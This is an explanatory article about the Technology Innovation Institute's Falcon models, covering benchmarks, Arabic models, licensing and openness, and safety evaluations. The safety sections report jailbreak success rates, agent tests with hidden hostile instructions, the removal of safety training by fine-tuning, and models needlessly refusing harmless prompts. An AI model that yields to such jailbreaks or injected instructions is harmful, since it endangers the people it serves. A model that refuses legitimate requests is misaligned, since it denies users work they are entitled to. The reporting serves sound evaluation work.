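Chaabane and colleagues built the reasoning model of January 2026 by training Falcon-H1-7B in two further stages. They first trained it on 3.1 million examples, many of them long worked solutions generated by another model. This stage produced most of the improvement. They found that the model improved more when trained on twelve different solutions to a problem than on four or eight, and that solutions from one "teacher" model worked better than a mixture from several, perhaps because the teachers' styles of reasoning conflicted. In the second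 stage, the model wrote several answers to the same problem, and training made it more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average.

The resulting model scored 88.1% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and 83.1% on the 2025 one. The 2025 score rose to 96.7% with DeepConf, a method in which the model attempts each problem many times, stops the attempts in which it has low confidence, and takes a vote among the rest. It used 38% fewer tokens than a comparable 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. But the method allows up to 512 attempts per problem, so a small model used this way is no longer especially cheap to run.

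Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) reports that the model reaches up to 1,500 tokens a second on one processor serving 64 requests at once, nearly double the speed of Qwen3-8B. It also reports that Falcon-H1R beat Apriel 1.5, which has twice as many parameters, by 1.9 percentage points on the 2024 AIME. The competition had 30 problems, so the lead is about half a problem. Falcon-H1R seems to match some larger models in mathematics, but the evidence that it surpasses them is weak.

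### Arabic, from text to speech

The center returned to Arabic in May 2025 with Falcon Arabic. TII trained it further on text originally written in Arabic rather than machine translations, to preserve natural usage and limit cultural bias. Falcon-H1 Arabic followed in January 2026, in sizes of 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters. Its training text included Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi dialects as well as Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language.

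Aletihad's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* reports that the largest version of Falcon-H1-Arabic scored 75.36% on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, ahead of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, which both came out in 2024. TII introduced the leaderboard and ran the tests with its own setup, although its *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* says the results usually differ from the official scores by less than one point.

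On 7 October 2026 TII announced three more specialized models, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). Falcon-Emirati, with 7 billion parameters, builds on Falcon-H1 Arabic and adds Emirati writing, material about local heritage and synthetic text in the dialect. Falcon ASR, with 1.6 billion parameters, transcribes speech in Emirati and standard Arabic, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and timestamps each word. Falcon OCR Arabic extracts text, tables and formulas from images of documents.

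Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83% on Alyah, higher than every open Arabic or multilingual model in the comparison. Alyah is TII's own benchmark, and all eight of its authors, including Hacid, published it under the institute's name. It was the first good test of Emirati idiom, poetry and everyday speech, and TII released it more than eight months before the model. But TII chose both what the test would cover and what the model would be trained on, so the score needs outside confirmation.

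Falcon ASR also has a serious competitor. TII reports that Falcon ASR beat a 30-billion-parameter model on Emirati speech. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, released a 2-billion-parameter model in July 2026 that covers all the major Arabic dialects, and describes it as the most accurate open model for Arabic.

### Hacid's priorities and the center's output

In interviews, Hacid talks most often about small, efficient models. In Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Arabic Version of Its Falcon LLM*, he said Falcon-H1 would bring powerful AI to edge devices, where privacy and quick responses matter. The center's largest model in 2023 had 180 billion parameters, while its largest Falcon-H1 model has 34 billion, and several of the smaller Falcon-H1 models would fit on a laptop.

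After the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention with its cheap models, Hacid told The National that solving real problems mattered more than cost alone, according to TII's summary of the interview. There is less evidence for this priority. The center promotes its models mainly through benchmark scores, and its announcements describe what hospitals, courts and ministries might do with them. The speech and document tools are a step toward solving real problems because each does a job that an office already needs done, but Al Bayan lists potential uses for them rather than actual customers.

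Hacid has set out more specific goals for Arabic. In the interview *Falcon-H1 Arabic*, he said he wanted models that cover more dialects, especially those with little written material, and that work with more than text. He also wanted Arabic versions of every capability that exists in English, such as stronger reasoning. The October release made progress on dialects, speech and images, but it didn't include an Arabic counterpart to Falcon-H1R.

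He also links efficiency to national capability, since a country can run a small model on its own machines and keep control of its data. TII now runs its own pretraining but still trains on Nvidia's processors, and Falcon-H1R learned much of its reasoning from another model's solutions.

By late 2026 Falcon is no longer among the strongest general-purpose open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. It is much more competitive among very small models, and some independent evidence supports this. Borobia and colleagues tested unmodified versions of Falcon-H1-0.5B and the newer, larger Qwen3.5-0.8B. Falcon scored 56.8% on general knowledge to Qwen's 48.9%, and the two were nearly level on science and common sense. Falcon also led in math by 40% to 35%, but on only 100 questions, too few for that gap to mean much.

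## What have the center's researchers said and done about openness and safety?

### The case for giving the models away

According to TIME's *Faisal Al Bannai*, Al Bannai decided to release Falcon for free as secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council, which oversees the center. He reasoned that good free models would make the UAE more credible in AI and attract talent. In May 2023 he told Reuters that the council wanted to contribute to the community and speed up the use of AI, as The Express Tribune reported.

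In her public comments at the time, Almazrouei talked about what people might build, pointing to uses in energy, health care and sustainability, according to The National (2023). The council's commercial arm, VentureOne, offered free computing power for the best ideas. In the November 2023 paper, Almazrouei and colleagues call language models "a foundational technology for the future of our civilization" and say developers should share them responsibly. They argue that sharing ideas widely speeds up technical and economic progress, which benefits everyone, and that a larger and more varied community can help make the models safer and more reliable.

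Hacid has kept this argument and added two of his own, fairness and independence. In Rest of World's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*, from August 2025, he said access to AI must be a right for everyone rather than a privilege of a few. He told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, in *How the UAE Is Building a Different Model of AI Power*, that an open model lets governments and companies keep control of their data and infrastructure. He also cites independence in favor of small models. He called openness a "strategic differentiator" for TII, which is close to Al Bannai's reasoning.

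On safety, Hacid says that transparency often makes AI safer, because people all over the world can test a model, criticize it and improve it. Outside researchers do need a model's weights for some tests. Borobia and colleagues, for example, used Falcon-H1's weights to switch off parts of the model and see what each part did, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with one of its closed models. But downloaded copies of an open model don't change when its developer fixes a flaw, whereas a company that runs a closed model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once.

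Hacid has said more about TII's precautions than about specific dangers. He told Rest of World that TII trains its models on human feedback, removes harmful content and works with international AI safety organizations, which the article doesn't name. TII is also building tools to observe how people use Falcon and to prevent misuse. Such monitoring is hard to reconcile with his aim of putting models on people's own devices. Some laptops can run Falcon3 offline, according to Capacity's *Inside Falcon*, and TII can't observe offline use.

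### What the licenses allow

Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B are licensed under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software license. Anyone may use, change, share or sell the models, as long as they pass on the license and its notices and mark the files they have changed. The license doesn't forbid any particular use, and TII can't revoke it.

TII released Falcon-180B under its own license, which the paper describes only as having restrictions related to responsible use. Later models use TII's Falcon license. According to Rest of World, it lets people use, modify and sell the models without paying fees, but they must credit TII and meet "ethical and lawful standards". Hacid said TII also keeps the right to update the terms or add other controls if safety concerns arise.

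These conditions give TII grounds to object to misuse, but they don't make it impossible, and a license is unlikely to deter someone planning a fraud. The conditions also match the models' power only loosely. Falcon-40B had no restrictions on use when it led the main ranking of open models, while much smaller and less prominent models have had them since.

The restrictions also affect what the models should be called. Under the definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licenses, such a license can't rule out particular uses. By that standard, Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B have an open-source license, but Falcon-180B, which its builders called the best open-source model available, does not. Inc. Arabia's *Gamechangers*, a 2026 profile of Hacid, uses the term "open-weight", which is more accurate for the family as a whole.

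### What TII released, and what K2 Horizon added

Besides the weights, TII published 600 billion of RefinedWeb's roughly 5 trillion tokens, two small models it had trained on RefinedWeb alone, and two detailed papers. Capacity credits TII with "publishing training data and methodologies", which is fair for the methods but overstates the data release, since the public sample is only about a sixth as large as the text used to train Falcon-180B. The 2023 paper's list of released items doesn't include the Gigatron training software or any intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training).

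Another Abu Dhabi institution has since been much more open. On 3 September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models, part of the university MBZUAI, released six models called K2 Horizon. Its founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that researchers could retrace the models' development and reproduce the results, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Abu Dhabi AI Institute Releases Fully Open-Source Models With Training Data, Code* (2026). Its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists what it released.

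| | Falcon, 2023 | K2 Horizon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 180 billion parameters | 375 billion parameters |
| Training data | 600 billion tokens of RefinedWeb | 21.6 terabytes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | none listed | 380 |
| Training code | short samples in the paper | full code, among 17 repositories |
| Training logs | none listed | 58 runs |
| License for the models | Apache 2.0, except Falcon-180B | Apache 2.0 |

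Even K2 Horizon's release is not quite complete, because for the later stages of training the institute published the software that generates the data but not the data itself. The comparison also spans three years in which expectations changed, though the same institute had already released an earlier model, K2-V2, on similar terms in 2025.

Hacid argues that openness improves safety, but how much it can help depends on what is released. With the weights alone, outsiders can find out that a model repeats a stereotype or gives dangerous advice. They need the training data to look for the text it learned this from, and the checkpoints to see when in training the behavior appeared. TII's releases support testing for such behavior well but support tracing its origins poorly.

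### Safety in the 2023 papers

The first Falcon papers were about pretraining. The researchers left alignment, the training that makes a model behave as people want, to future work, but released lightly tuned chat versions as demonstrations. They strongly recommended that anyone deploying Falcon add guardrails and test for bias and harm in the intended use, and suggested that training on human feedback might help the models resist hostile prompts.

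The paper's model card, a standard summary of a model's uses and limits, rules out production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" and warns that the models will carry the stereotypes and biases common online. The builders had checked toxicity only in the training data, not in the models' output. Penedo and colleagues had scored RefinedWeb with Perspective API, an automated tool that looks for "content that is rude or disrespectful", and found it about as toxic as The Pile. This measure misses social bias and harmfulness, as both papers acknowledge, so politely worded instructions for making a weapon could pass.

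The researchers were candid about what they hadn't done, and left the remaining work to whoever used the models. A hospital or a bank might be able to do that work, but a small company attracted by a free model probably couldn't, and small companies were among the users TII hoped to reach.

### Training Falcon to refuse

Center staff took up some of this work in 2024. Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, started from Falcon2-11B and a public dataset that pairs safer and less safe answers to the same prompt. Hacid is one of the six authors. They compared several training methods, of which the best known is direct preference optimization. It adjusts the model to make this quantity smaller:

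loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(safe) / p₀(safe)) − log(p(unsafe) / p₀(unsafe)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a change in probability affects the loss. At the start of training, p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, the loss falls to 0.22.

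Alami and colleagues measured safety with Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe. Falcon2-11B's safety score rose from 57.64% to 99.90%, and its toxicity score under hostile prompting fell from over 0.6 to below 0.07. General ability declined, however, especially in mathematics. They got the best balance between safety and general ability with Safe-NCA, a method that also penalizes the model for making either answer much more likely than it was originally.

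The classifier judged about 42% of the original Falcon2-11B's answers unsafe, and TII had released that model four months before the paper came out. The final score calls for some caution because any answer outside six harmful categories counts as safe. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score 100%.

Two of the authors, Alami and Mohamed El Amine Seddik, later worked on Falcon-H1R, the January 2026 reasoning model. Its training data included some safety examples. Chaabane and colleagues tested the model on 81,970 prompts from public safety benchmarks, again using Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They scored its written reasoning and final answers, separately and together.

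| What the classifier read | Judged safe |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 92.60% |
| Reasoning and answer | 98.18% |
| Answer only | 98.19% |

This is a much larger test than anything in the 2023 papers, and the results are good, though a 98.19% rate of safe answers leaves about 1,500 unsafe ones. The model did worst on a set of 50 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. It gave unsafe answers to five of them.

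Chaabane and colleagues say the lower score for reasoning isn't a safety failure, because the model has to think about a harmful request before it can refuse. That may explain many cases, but there is also reason to doubt the classifier that judged safety. The share it judged safe rose by more than five points when the answer was added to the reasoning, even though adding an answer doesn't remove anything harmful. Either the classifier raised many false alarms when it read the reasoning alone, or it missed harmful reasoning that ended in a polite refusal. Chaabane and colleagues suggest that organizations may prefer to hide the reasoning from users, but anyone who downloads the weights can read all of it.

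The test also does little to measure excessive caution. One of its benchmarks, XSTest, is designed to find models that refuse harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a computer program, and more than half of its 450 prompts are harmless. Chaabane and colleagues scored the responses only for unsafe content, so a needless refusal counted as a success.

The K2 Horizon tests are more varied. The institute put each model through 88 sets of chat prompts, including ten on needless refusals, and compared the largest with two leading Chinese models. It also built 311 agent tasks, some with hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file. It reported that the largest model wrongly refused about half of the hardest harmless prompts and resisted jailbreaks less well than K2-V2. The institute also warns that its chat scores are probably optimistic, because a real attacker would adapt to the model's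 replies.

### Does releasing the weights add risk?

Critics of open release worry that developers are giving away powerful systems they don't understand. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* compares open-source AI to a Ferrari engine with no brakes. The worry is most serious for weights because their release is permanent. If someone later discovers a dangerous ability, TII can change its license or take down the files, but it can't delete the copies. Safety training offers limited protection. Kumar (2024) demonstrated in *Overriding Safety protections of Open-source Models* that people who hold the weights can undo it with further training. A developer therefore needs to know before release what a model could do without its safety training. The 2023 papers contain no test of this, and the Falcon-H1R tests measure how often the model misbehaves rather than how much harm it could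 do.

The usual reply is that a model adds risk only if it lets people do something they couldn't already do. A small model that is weaker than others anyone can download adds very little risk, even if people can easily remove its safety training.

This is a good defense of most of what the center has released under Hacid, because Falcon2-11B, Falcon3, Falcon Mamba and the smaller Falcon-H1 models were all well behind the best open models of their day. It also mostly applies to the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 and Falcon-H1R, which rivaled larger models that were already open and so made existing abilities cheaper to run rather than creating new ones. In 2023 it applied to Falcon-7B, which its builders ranked below GPT-3.

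It doesn't cover the two models that made the center famous, Falcon-40B and Falcon-180B, which were among the leading open models of 2023. They add little risk now, but TII couldn't rely on that when it released them.

The reply is also weaker for Arabic, where the center's models are closer to the best available. Falcon-Emirati's command of the local dialect, for example, would help someone write fraudulent messages to people in the UAE. General safety tests may miss such local risks. When the K2 Horizon researchers tested harmful requests about UAE institutions and public figures, their largest model refused 99.5% of them and the two Chinese models refused 96%.

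The reply also doesn't address the 2023 model card's warnings about ordinary harms. A model too weak to endanger the world can still give a patient bad advice or treat job applicants unfairly, and it may do so more often than a strong one.
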